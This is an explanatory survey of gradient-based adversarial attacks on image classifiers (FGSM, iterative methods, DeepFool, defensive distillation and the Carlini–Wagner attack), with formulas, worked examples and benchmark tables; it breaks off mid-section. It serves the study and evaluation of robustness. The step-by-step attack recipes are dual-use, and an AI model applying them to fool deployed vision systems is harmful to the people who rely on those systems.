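# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on deep neural networks: what surveys and benchmarks show about their effectiveness

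## What a gradient-based attack is and how its success is measured

A gradient-based adversarial attack slightly changes a neural network's input to make the network answer wrongly, and it uses the network's derivatives to choose the change. The change is called the perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, gives a typical case. VGG-19, a widely used classifier, correctly labeled a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence. After an attack that changed no color value by more than 4/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice, VGG-19 misclassified the photograph.

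The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary. The latest final edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. It classes attacks that produce such inputs as evasion attacks, which leave the trained network unchanged, and separates them from poisoning attacks, which tamper with a model during training. NIST (2026) published a draft successor, Special Publication 2400-102, on November 9 and is taking comments until December 18, but the 2025 definitions stand until NIST finalizes the draft. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions on its own, and uses "SI" (for super intelligence) where the 2025 edition has "AI".

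### The loss and its two gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A color image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. The network uses these values to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

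The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is 0.01 when that probability is 99%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%.

The loss depends on both the network's weights and the values of the image. During training, engineers adjust the weights to lower the loss, using the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight while the images stay fixed. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed, computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each image value, and changes those values to raise the loss. These derivatives form the input gradient, which has one entry per image value, or 3,072 for the small color image. If the entry for one value is 0.5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005.

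Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the whole input gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the network. An attacker who could only run the network forward would have to estimate the gradient by changing the image's 3,072 values slightly, one at a time. The gradient is accurate only close to the image where it was computed, so most attacks take many small steps and recompute it at each one. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 102 attack implementations, allowed each attack 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 steps that each use one forward and one backward pass.

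Attackers can use a different loss from the one used to train the network. A common choice is the difference of logits, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. The attacker tries to lower this difference, which falls below zero exactly when the classifier errs.

### Perturbation size and the test sets

An attacker who can replace the whole image can make any classifier fail, so a claim about an attack must include a measure of how much the image changed. Four measures, called norms, are standard. The table gives each norm for two perturbations of a 32×32 color image. One changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, and the other changes a single value by 1, the full range.

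| Norm | Definition | All values moved by 8/255 | One value moved by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of values changed | 3,072 | 1 |
| L1 | Sum of absolute changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| L2 | Euclidean length: square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.74 | 1 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |

The single-value change is the smaller of the two by L0, L1 and L2, but it is about 32 times as large as the other by L∞. The kind of perturbation an attacker finds therefore depends on which norm they must keep low. Keeping L0 low favors a few large changes, while keeping L∞ low favors a faint change almost everywhere. For this reason, researchers build attacks for particular norms. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), for instance, has separate attacks for L0, L2 and L∞. The choice of norm also changes how robust a model looks.

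The perturbation budget, written ε, is the maximum size of the change an attack may make to an input. A budget of 8/255 in L∞ lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

The experiments often use three labeled image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small color pictures of animals and vehicles, and ImageNet contains photographs of many sizes, which researchers usually crop and scale to 224×224 pixels.

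| Test set | Image size | Values per image | Classes | L2 size of moving every value by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, gray | 784 | 10 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, color | 3,072 | 10 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 224×224, color (usual) | 150,528 | 1,000 | 12.2 |

L2 budgets are not comparable across test sets, as the last column shows. An L2 budget of 1.74 is enough to change every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, but spread evenly over an ImageNet image, it changes each value by little more than 1/255.

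Norms are a proxy for whether a person would still give the altered image its original label, which is harder to define. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm budgets are a very limited model of real threats, since a real attacker may rotate an image or alter it in other ways that no norm captures. They defend the practice on the grounds that a precise limit makes results comparable, and that a model which fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. However, robustness within a norm budget does not guarantee robustness to changes outside it.

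### What the attacker knows and wants

Computing an input gradient requires the network's architecture and weights. An attack that uses this information is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks it and may at most be able to submit images and see the network's outputs. The attacker can estimate gradients from many queries, or build adversarial examples on a different model, called the surrogate, and hope that they also fool the target.

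Definitions of a white-box attack differ on whether the attacker must know the training data as well as the model's architecture and parameters. Vassilev and colleagues require this, and label everything between white-box and black-box access "gray-box", including attacks by someone who has the weights but not the data. Guo and colleagues require only the architecture and parameters. Papers on gradient-based attacks generally use the looser definition, because an attacker doesn't need the training data to compute the gradient.

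The argument for white-box tests is that they approximate the worst case, even though few real attackers have a copy of a company's weights. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference, but an attacker who searches for the failure may find it. They also cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

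Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is harder because the model must give a specific wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. The difference matters most on ImageNet, where the 1,000 classes include many dog breeds and an untargeted attack may succeed just by making the model mistake one breed of terrier for another.

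### Two optimization problems

Attackers want a wrong answer and a small perturbation, and the two pull against each other. Cinà and colleagues sort attacks by which of the two the attacker fixes in advance. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the worst error within it:

> Find the perturbation δ that makes the loss on x + δ as high as possible, subject to size(δ) ≤ ε.

A minimum-norm attack takes the error as given and looks for the smallest change that causes it:

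> Find the perturbation δ with the smallest size, subject to the classifier giving x + δ a class other than the correct one.

Here x is the original image, and size is measured by whichever norm the attacker has chosen. In both problems, every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1 to be a valid image. For a targeted attack, the first problem becomes lowering the loss for the chosen class, and the second requires the model to predict that class.

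Each kind of result can be converted into the other. Counting how many of a minimum-norm attack's perturbations fall within a given ε shows how often it succeeds at that budget. To estimate minimum perturbations from fixed-budget attacks, Cinà and colleagues ran each attack at a series of budgets and searched for the smallest at which it succeeded.

Researchers usually can't solve either problem exactly for networks of realistic size, so when an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed one. A successful attack is conclusive because anyone can check the example it found. Measured robustness is therefore an upper limit on true robustness, and a better attack can only lower the measured figure.

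### Success rates and what they leave out

Researchers mostly report fixed-budget attacks by attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still gets right under attack. For minimum-norm attacks, researchers usually report the median perturbation size, the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

Suppose researchers attack one model on five images and record the smallest successful perturbation for each, once in L∞ and once in L2. The model misclassifies image A even without a perturbation.

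| Image | Smallest L∞ perturbation | Smallest L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| A (already wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/255 | 0.15 |
| C | 3/255 | 0.60 |
| D | 6/255 | 0.40 |
| E | 12/255 | 0.90 |

With an L∞ budget of 4/255, the attack succeeds on images A, B and C, a rate of 60%. With 8/255, it also succeeds on D, and the rate is 80%. An L2 budget of 0.5 also gives 60%, but for A, B and D, so the same rate can come from different sets of images. An L2 budget of 1 gives 100%. If the researchers leave out A, the L∞ rates fall to 50% and 75%, and the median L∞ perturbation rises from 3/255 to 4.5/255.

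Papers differ in how they count images that the model misclassifies before any attack. Carlini and colleagues observe that many papers require the model to classify the original image correctly, while some count any input for which the attack changes the model's answer. Taken literally, the second rule would count an attack as successful when it turns a wrong answer into a right one. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 classifiers, counts an untargeted attack as successful whenever the predicted label differs from the true one. Cinà and colleagues define robust accuracy as one minus the success rate and set it equal to ordinary accuracy at a budget of zero, so an attack that changes nothing still counts as successful on every image the model misclassifies.

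The choice of which images to count can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose two classifiers face the same attack at the same ε on 1,000 test images. The first classifies 800 correctly without the attack and 400 under it, while the second classifies 950 correctly without the attack and 430 under it. Counted over all images, the attack succeeds 60% of the time on the first model and 57% on the second, so the second looks safer. Counted over only the images that each model classified correctly without the attack, the rates are 50% and 55%, so the first looks safer. Robust accuracy avoids this ambiguity because it is always counted over all images, and here it is 40% for the first model and 43% for the second. Both success rates can be calculated from robust accuracy and the accuracy without an attack.

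Some published figures are also easy to misread because of how the attack budgets were set. The success rates in *AttackBench*'s result tables are for an unlimited budget, where a working attack should reach 100% and anything much lower points to a fault in the attack or its code. They shouldn't be compared with success rates at a budget of 8/255. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports each model's accuracy under L∞ attack at a budget chosen so that the best attack would leave that model with roughly 50% accuracy. Readers can use these accuracies to rank the attacks, but can learn almost nothing from them about which model is more robust.

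Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the perturbation budget ε, and extending the plot until the attack succeeds on every image. The plot is also a check on the attack, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If the success rate falls as ε grows, the attack has missed perturbations that would have succeeded.

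## The first attacks and the fast gradient sign method, 2013 to 2016

Researchers were deliberately fooling classifiers years before deep networks became popular. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field by Biggio and Roli, traces the first adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing a few words per email. A linear filter adds up one weight per word, so a spammer who knows the weights knows which words to change first. Nonlinear classifiers don't give each word a fixed weight, and many researchers thought this made them safer. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tried to get malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Only 0.025% of the files evaded it, which they attributed to the detector's nonlinearity.

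The gradient shows how a small change to each input value would affect a classifier's score. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used it in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). Their attack takes a small step in the direction that lowers the "malicious" score, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If a step exceeds the allowed change, the attack moves the input back to the limit. They tested it on PDF detectors that count how often each of about 100 keywords appears in a file. The attack could only add keywords, since removing content might break the file. Adding 5 to 10 was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear detector.

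Small neural networks seemed much harder to evade because their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file toward known harmless ones, the attack no longer stopped early and succeeded far more often. This is an early case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although the model isn't robust.

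### The L-BFGS attack on deep networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tried to understand what deep networks learn by looking for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. The changes they found were almost invisible, although according to Biggio and Roli, the researchers had expected significant changes to the background or the object itself.

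Theirs is a targeted minimum-norm attack in L2. To make the search feasible on a deep network, the researchers replaced the requirement of a wrong answer with a penalty:

The attack searches for the perturbation r that minimizes c · size(r) + loss(x + r, chosen label), while keeping every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss is low when the network assigns a high probability to the chosen label, and the constant c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation r is penalized. If c is too high, r stays close to zero and the predicted label doesn't change, while a c that is too low makes r larger than necessary. The researchers therefore solved the problem repeatedly with different values of c. The attack is named after the optimizer they used, L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients.

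The attack worked on every network and image tested. It made AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, label several unrelated pictures as ostriches. Over 64 examples, the root-mean-square change in pixel values averaged 0.0065, less than 2/255.

The result was surprising because these networks were accurate on new images and tolerated random noise. One MNIST network with two hidden layers misclassified 1.54% of the test images. The attack raised its error to 100% on the training images with an average change of 0.065. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors on those images, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of them. Some adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different images, so they weren't an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be too improbable to turn up in a test set, yet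 so densely scattered that there is one near almost every image.

The search was slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that it took more than 50 seconds per image on a laptop for one CIFAR-10 network. At that speed, attacking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once would take about 29 days. This made it impractical to train large networks on adversarial examples, which have to be recomputed as the network changes.

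### The linearity argument and FGSM

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and that explanations based on extreme nonlinearity or pockets of adversarial inputs were unnecessary.

Their argument starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Changing one value by some amount moves the score by that amount times the weight. Under an L∞ budget of ε, every value may move by up to ε, regardless of what happens to the others. The attacker can therefore treat each value separately, and the largest increase comes from raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε. Only the sign of each weight matters for the step. The size of the weight determines how much that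 value contributes. The total shift is

> ε × number of inputs × mean absolute weight.

For a CIFAR-10 image, with a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.96. In a two-class model where a positive score means "cat", that is enough to turn a correct prediction with a score of 0.9, or 71% confidence, into a wrong one. If all the weights have size 0.01 and the direction of each change is random, the typical shift is only about 0.017. This is why a network can classify correctly under random noise and still fail under a much smaller, deliberately chosen perturbation. The shift from a chosen perturbation also grows with the number of inputs, provided the weights don't shrink as inputs are added, so changes too faint to notice can together move the score a lot.

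A step proportional to the weights would be worse under L∞, because only the value with the largest weight would use its full allowance. (Other norms have other best steps.)

Deep networks aren't linear, but their designers often choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as linear around the image and took the same step, using the input gradient in place of the weights. They called this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

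> adversarial image = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one forward and one backward pass. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed it at 0.18 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network where L-BFGS took over 50 seconds.

The table gives the error rates Goodfellow and colleagues measured. The softmax classifier is a linear model with no hidden layers. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. An RBF network responds strongly only near particular reference points.

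| Model | Test set | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These budgets are large. An ε of 0.25 is about 64/255, eight times the 8/255 now common for CIFAR-10. The researchers argued that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits, and budgets of up to 0.3 remain common on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is harder to interpret. It would be 25.5/255 as a change in pixel values, but the network received images processed as in *Maxout Networks* (2013), with their contrast normalized and correlations between pixels removed. The budget therefore has no exact equivalent in 255ths,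 and the error rate isn't comparable with modern ones.

The success of such a crude step supports the linearity argument, as does the RBF network's very low confidence in its mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues also followed one MNIST image along the FGSM direction and found that the logits changed in nearly straight lines and the network gave wrong answers over long stretches. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and found more nonlinearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions. FGSM can work despite this nonlinearity because it only has to raise the loss by the end of the step, so its success is weaker evidence for the linearity argument than it first seemed. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial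 Neural Networks* (2021) reviews the older explanations alongside a later rival, which is that networks rely on features that predict the label but that small perturbations can reverse.

FGSM was also fast enough to use during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST, giving equal weight to the original images and newly generated FGSM versions of them, and its error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%. They tested the trained network only with FGSM-style perturbations.

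### Repeated steps and printed photographs

The obvious improvement on FGSM is to take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method (BIM), which other papers call I-FGSM. It works as follows:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient and move every value by 1/255 in the direction of its sign.
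3. Return any value that has moved more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat from step 2, for 10 steps at ε = 8/255 or 20 steps at ε = 16/255.

Iterating lets the attack reverse a change to a value when the gradient changes sign between steps, and change some values by less than the full ε. FGSM changes every value with a nonzero gradient by the full ε. The researchers also tried a targeted version, which steps toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original image, so that confusing two dog breeds doesn't count as a success.

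They then asked whether the perturbations would survive outside the computer. They printed original and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone under ordinary indoor light, cropped the pictures automatically and gave them to Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier they had attacked. Each setting used 102 randomly chosen images. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier got right again after printing and photographing. These are the results at ε = 16/255:

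| Attack | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on photos of them | Accuracy on photos of originals | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on the digital files worked worst once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtler perturbations that iterative attacks find, which depend on fine adjustments between pixels that a printer and camera blur away. Perturbations with smaller budgets survived less well, and the destruction rate for FGSM was 61.1% at 2/255. When the attacker picked only images that the classifier got confidently wrong before printing, the destruction rate fell to 5.1% for FGSM at 16/255 but rose to 60% for BIM.

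None of these attacks took the printer or camera into account, so the experiment showed what an attacker could achieve without adapting to either. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, with six images, and found the simple attacks less effective. At budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, printing destroyed the perturbations from standard FGSM and an iterative attack. When the researchers computed the loss from the classifier's outputs on the photographed images, the same attacks reduced accuracy to zero in many settings.

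### Adversarial training on ImageNet and label leaking

The same three researchers tested adversarial training at a much larger scale in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet using 50 machines and replaced half the images in each batch with adversarial versions made against the current state of the network. They chose ε at random, up to 16/255, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value.

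In one experiment, a network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on FGSM images (88.7% at ε = 8/255) than on the original images (76.6%). This effect is called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, and its single step changes the image predictably, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The accuracy gain disappeared with a one-step attack toward the least likely class, which doesn't require the correct label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) later reported label leaking even without correct labels. It found that a small step along the gradient could lower the loss on networks trained with one-step examples, which suggests that one-step training itself contributed to label leaking.

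For their main experiment, Kurakin and colleagues therefore trained on the one-step least-likely-class attack. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Attack at test time | ε = 2/255, ordinary training | ε = 2/255, adversarial training | ε = 8/255, ordinary training | ε = 8/255, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 30.8% | 73.5% | 27.2% | 74.5% |
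| BIM | 31.4% | 30.0% | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 23.3% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the original images by less than one percentage point and removed almost all the damage from one-step attacks, but it gave almost no protection against iterative attacks. Training on iterative examples didn't help either, though the researchers thought that much larger networks might learn from them.

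A single step can also miss many adversarial examples for the ordinary network. When ε doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, the network's accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 27.2% to 29.5%. Even BIM left 26.4% of images correctly classified at 8/255, while the iterative least-likely-class attack left 1.8%.

### FGSM as a test of robustness

By the end of 2016, researchers had good reason to distrust FGSM but still relied heavily on one-step tests. Kurakin and colleagues advised against evaluating robustness with FGSM because of label leaking, and recommended one-step attacks that don't use the correct label. They described adversarial training as the most secure defense known. They knew it failed against iterative attacks, but expected it to give some protection against attackers who couldn't access the network's weights, because iterative attacks transferred less often between networks.

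*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed why this was too optimistic. A network can lower its loss on one-step examples by becoming robust, or by curving its loss surface sharply around each image so that the gradient there points in a direction unhelpful to an attacker. Training rewards both equally, and the ImageNet network had learned the second. At ε = 16/256, one-step perturbations computed from its own gradient caused an error rate of 26.6%, while those computed on a different, undefended network caused 36.3%, so an attacker without access to the weights did better than one with access. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found the same gradient masking in a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM at 8/255. *Make Some Noise* (2022) avoided this masking in one-step training by adding random noise to the image before the step.

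A low error rate under FGSM is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially if the model trained on FGSM examples. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that FGSM was never meant as a strong test and should never be the only attack in an evaluation. An iterative attack should reduce accuracy more than FGSM does, so comparing the two is a useful check. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reported that in the published evaluation of a defense called Sabre, accuracy was higher after 100 iterative steps than after one FGSM step, and listed this among the signs that the evaluation was flawed. FGSM is still used. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses it as the main gradient-based test, alongside an attack that needs only the model's output labels, and the benchmark's "hardened" models are trained on FGSM examples.

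## Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, 2015 to 2017

FGSM can't measure how fragile a network is, because the attacker fixes the step size in advance, and when a step succeeds, a much smaller one might have worked too. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2015, estimates the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary and moves the image just that far. It is an untargeted minimum-norm attack, usually run in L2.

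### DeepFool

Consider a linear classifier with two classes, which predicts one class when its score is positive and the other when it is negative. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is flat for a linear model. Moving straight toward the boundary changes the score by the length of the weight vector for each unit of distance, so

> distance to the boundary = size of the score ÷ length of the weight vector.

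If the score is 1.2 and the weight vector has length 4, the boundary is 1.2/4 = 0.3 away, so no smaller L2 perturbation can change the answer. The attacker reaches the boundary by subtracting 1.2/4² = 0.075 times the weight vector from the image.

The boundaries of a deep network curve, and there is one for every other class. DeepFool treats them all as flat near the current image and proceeds as follows:

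1. Compute the score of every class and the gradient of each score.
2. For each other class, divide its gap to the original class's score by the length of the difference between the two gradients. The result estimates the distance to that class's boundary.
3. Move the image straight to the nearest estimated boundary.
4. If the network still predicts the original class, repeat from step 1.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps often end on the boundary and not past it.

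The class with the nearest decision boundary isn't always the one with the second-highest score. If the score for "cat" is 1 higher than for "dog" and 3 higher than for "truck", and the corresponding gradient differences have lengths 2 and 10, dividing each score gap by its length gives estimated distances of 0.5 and 0.3. DeepFool therefore moves the input toward "truck". For L∞, it divides by the sum of the absolute gradient differences instead and changes every input value by the same amount, as FGSM does, but it computes that amount.

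DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. It isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, since each step uses only the local slope. The table gives the average perturbation as a percentage of the image's size in the same norm. LeNet and Network in Network are small convolutional networks, and CaffeNet and GoogLeNet are larger ones.

| Network | Test set | DeepFool, L2 | L-BFGS, L2 | FGSM, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ | FGSM, L∞ |
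|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 20% | 25% | 100% | 10% | 26% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 11% | 12% | 39% | 4% | 11% |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 12% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 13% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.27% | – | 3.5% | – | – |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.19% | – | 4.7% | – | – |

DeepFool's perturbations were only slightly smaller than those of L-BFGS, but DeepFool was over 45 times as fast on Network in Network, taking 1.1 seconds. FGSM's perturbations were much larger than DeepFool's, though measuring them in L2 overstates the gap because FGSM is built for L∞. In L∞, FGSM's perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with three to five times in L2. The comparison also used a single ε for FGSM on each network, the smallest at which the network misclassified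 90% of the images, so easy images received the same large perturbation as hard ones.

The choice of attack also changed conclusions about training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained each network for five more passes through the data, using only perturbed images. Training on DeepFool's images raised the average perturbation needed to fool the MNIST networks by about 50%, while training on FGSM's images sometimes lowered it. The researchers suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large, and found that doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations also made the trained network less robust. When they used FGSM to measure the robustness of one FGSM-trained network, the benefit of training appeared larger than it was, and an initial loss of robustness did not show up.

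### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defense that required no adversarial examples. Distillation normally trains a small network to imitate a larger one. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size and a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before turning the logits into probabilities. With logits of 5 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 99.3% at T = 1 but only 51.2% at T = 100. The defense has four steps:

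1. Train a first network on the correct labels at a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities it gives each training image.
3. Train a second network at the same temperature, using those probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the second network.

The researchers hoped that the second network would learn more from probabilities than from single labels. If the first network assigns a badly written 7 a 60% probability of being a 7 and a 40% probability of being a 1, the second learns that the two digits look alike. They argued that this would make the second network smoother, meaning that its output would change less when the input changes slightly.

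The researchers tested defensive distillation against the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted L0 attack. JSMA uses gradients to find the few input values whose change most favors the target class, sets them to an extreme, and repeats, here changing at most 112 values. At temperature T = 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Distillation changed accuracy on unmodified inputs by less than 1.4 percentage points. A follow-up paper, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), reported that FGSM's success rate on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell from 88.03% to below 1.5%.

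The gradients had also almost vanished for most CIFAR-10 test images. Their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that an attacker would need larger perturbations. They also wrote that the defense wouldn't start an arms race, because existing attacks were already close to optimal against any model and it wasn't clear how an attacker could adapt.

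### Why the gradients vanished

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found a simpler explanation for the tiny gradients. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger to give confident answers. After training, the division stops but the logits stay large. On MNIST, the sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

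Logits this large push the probabilities very close to 0 or 1. If the correct class's logit exceeds another's by 5, the other class has a probability of about 0.7%. If it exceeds it by 500, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is that class's predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. Once the probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0, all these derivatives are zero, and the attack can't use them to choose how to change the input.

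But multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so it doesn't move the decision boundaries. In the linear example, the score becomes 120 and the weight vector's length becomes 400, so the distance is still 0.3. Small probability gradients therefore don't indicate how far away the nearest adversarial example is.

Carlini and Wagner tested this by modifying JSMA to divide the logits by T again before computing gradients. They also made two smaller changes to the attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of attempts against a distilled MNIST network, changing 36 pixels on average, and on 86% against an ordinary network, changing 45. They cautioned that the comparison wasn't quite fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

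### The Carlini and Wagner attack

The same two researchers then built a stronger attack that doesn't depend on knowing the defense's temperature. They presented it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and other papers call it C&W. Like the L-BFGS attack, it is a targeted minimum-norm attack that combines the size of the perturbation and a loss in one quantity. In L2, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes

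> size(δ)² + c · f(x + δ),

where the constant c sets how much the loss f matters. The loss compares logits:

> f = the larger of (highest logit among the other classes − logit of the chosen class) and −κ.

The confidence parameter κ (kappa) sets how far the chosen class must lead before a bigger lead no longer lowers the loss. The table traces a hypothetical attack that tries to make the network classify a cat as a dog, with cross-entropy for comparison.

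| Stage | Cat logit | Dog logit | Ship logit | Loss, κ = 0 | Loss, κ = 2 | Cross-entropy for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.13 |
| Nearly there | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.81 |
| Just misclassified | 4.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.49 |
| Confidently misclassified | 3.6 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 0 | −2.0 | 0.09 |

With κ = 0, the loss is zero as soon as "dog" has the highest logit. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that the optimizer then only shrinks the perturbation. Cross-entropy is still 0.49 at that point, so minimizing it would keep raising the model's confidence in "dog" even if that made the perturbation larger. An attacker may want the extra confidence when the example has to fool a second model, and can get it by raising κ. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main results.

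Every value of the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping values after each step disturbs optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next, so C&W replaces each image value with a new variable w:

> image value = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2.

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so any w gives a valid image value. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. The attack can adjust w freely with Adam, an optimizer widely used to train networks. This change of variable mattered less than the loss. In tests on MNIST, plain clipping with the same loss gave perturbations of almost the same size.

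The remaining choice is c. In one MNIST test, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and always succeeded with c above 1 but found larger perturbations. C&W therefore uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. The attack may also start from several random points near the image, in case one search gets stuck. Finally, it rounds the image to whole steps of 1/255 and, if rounding makes the attack fail, repairs the image by adjusting one value at a time.

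The other two norms need extra machinery because gradient descent handles them badly:

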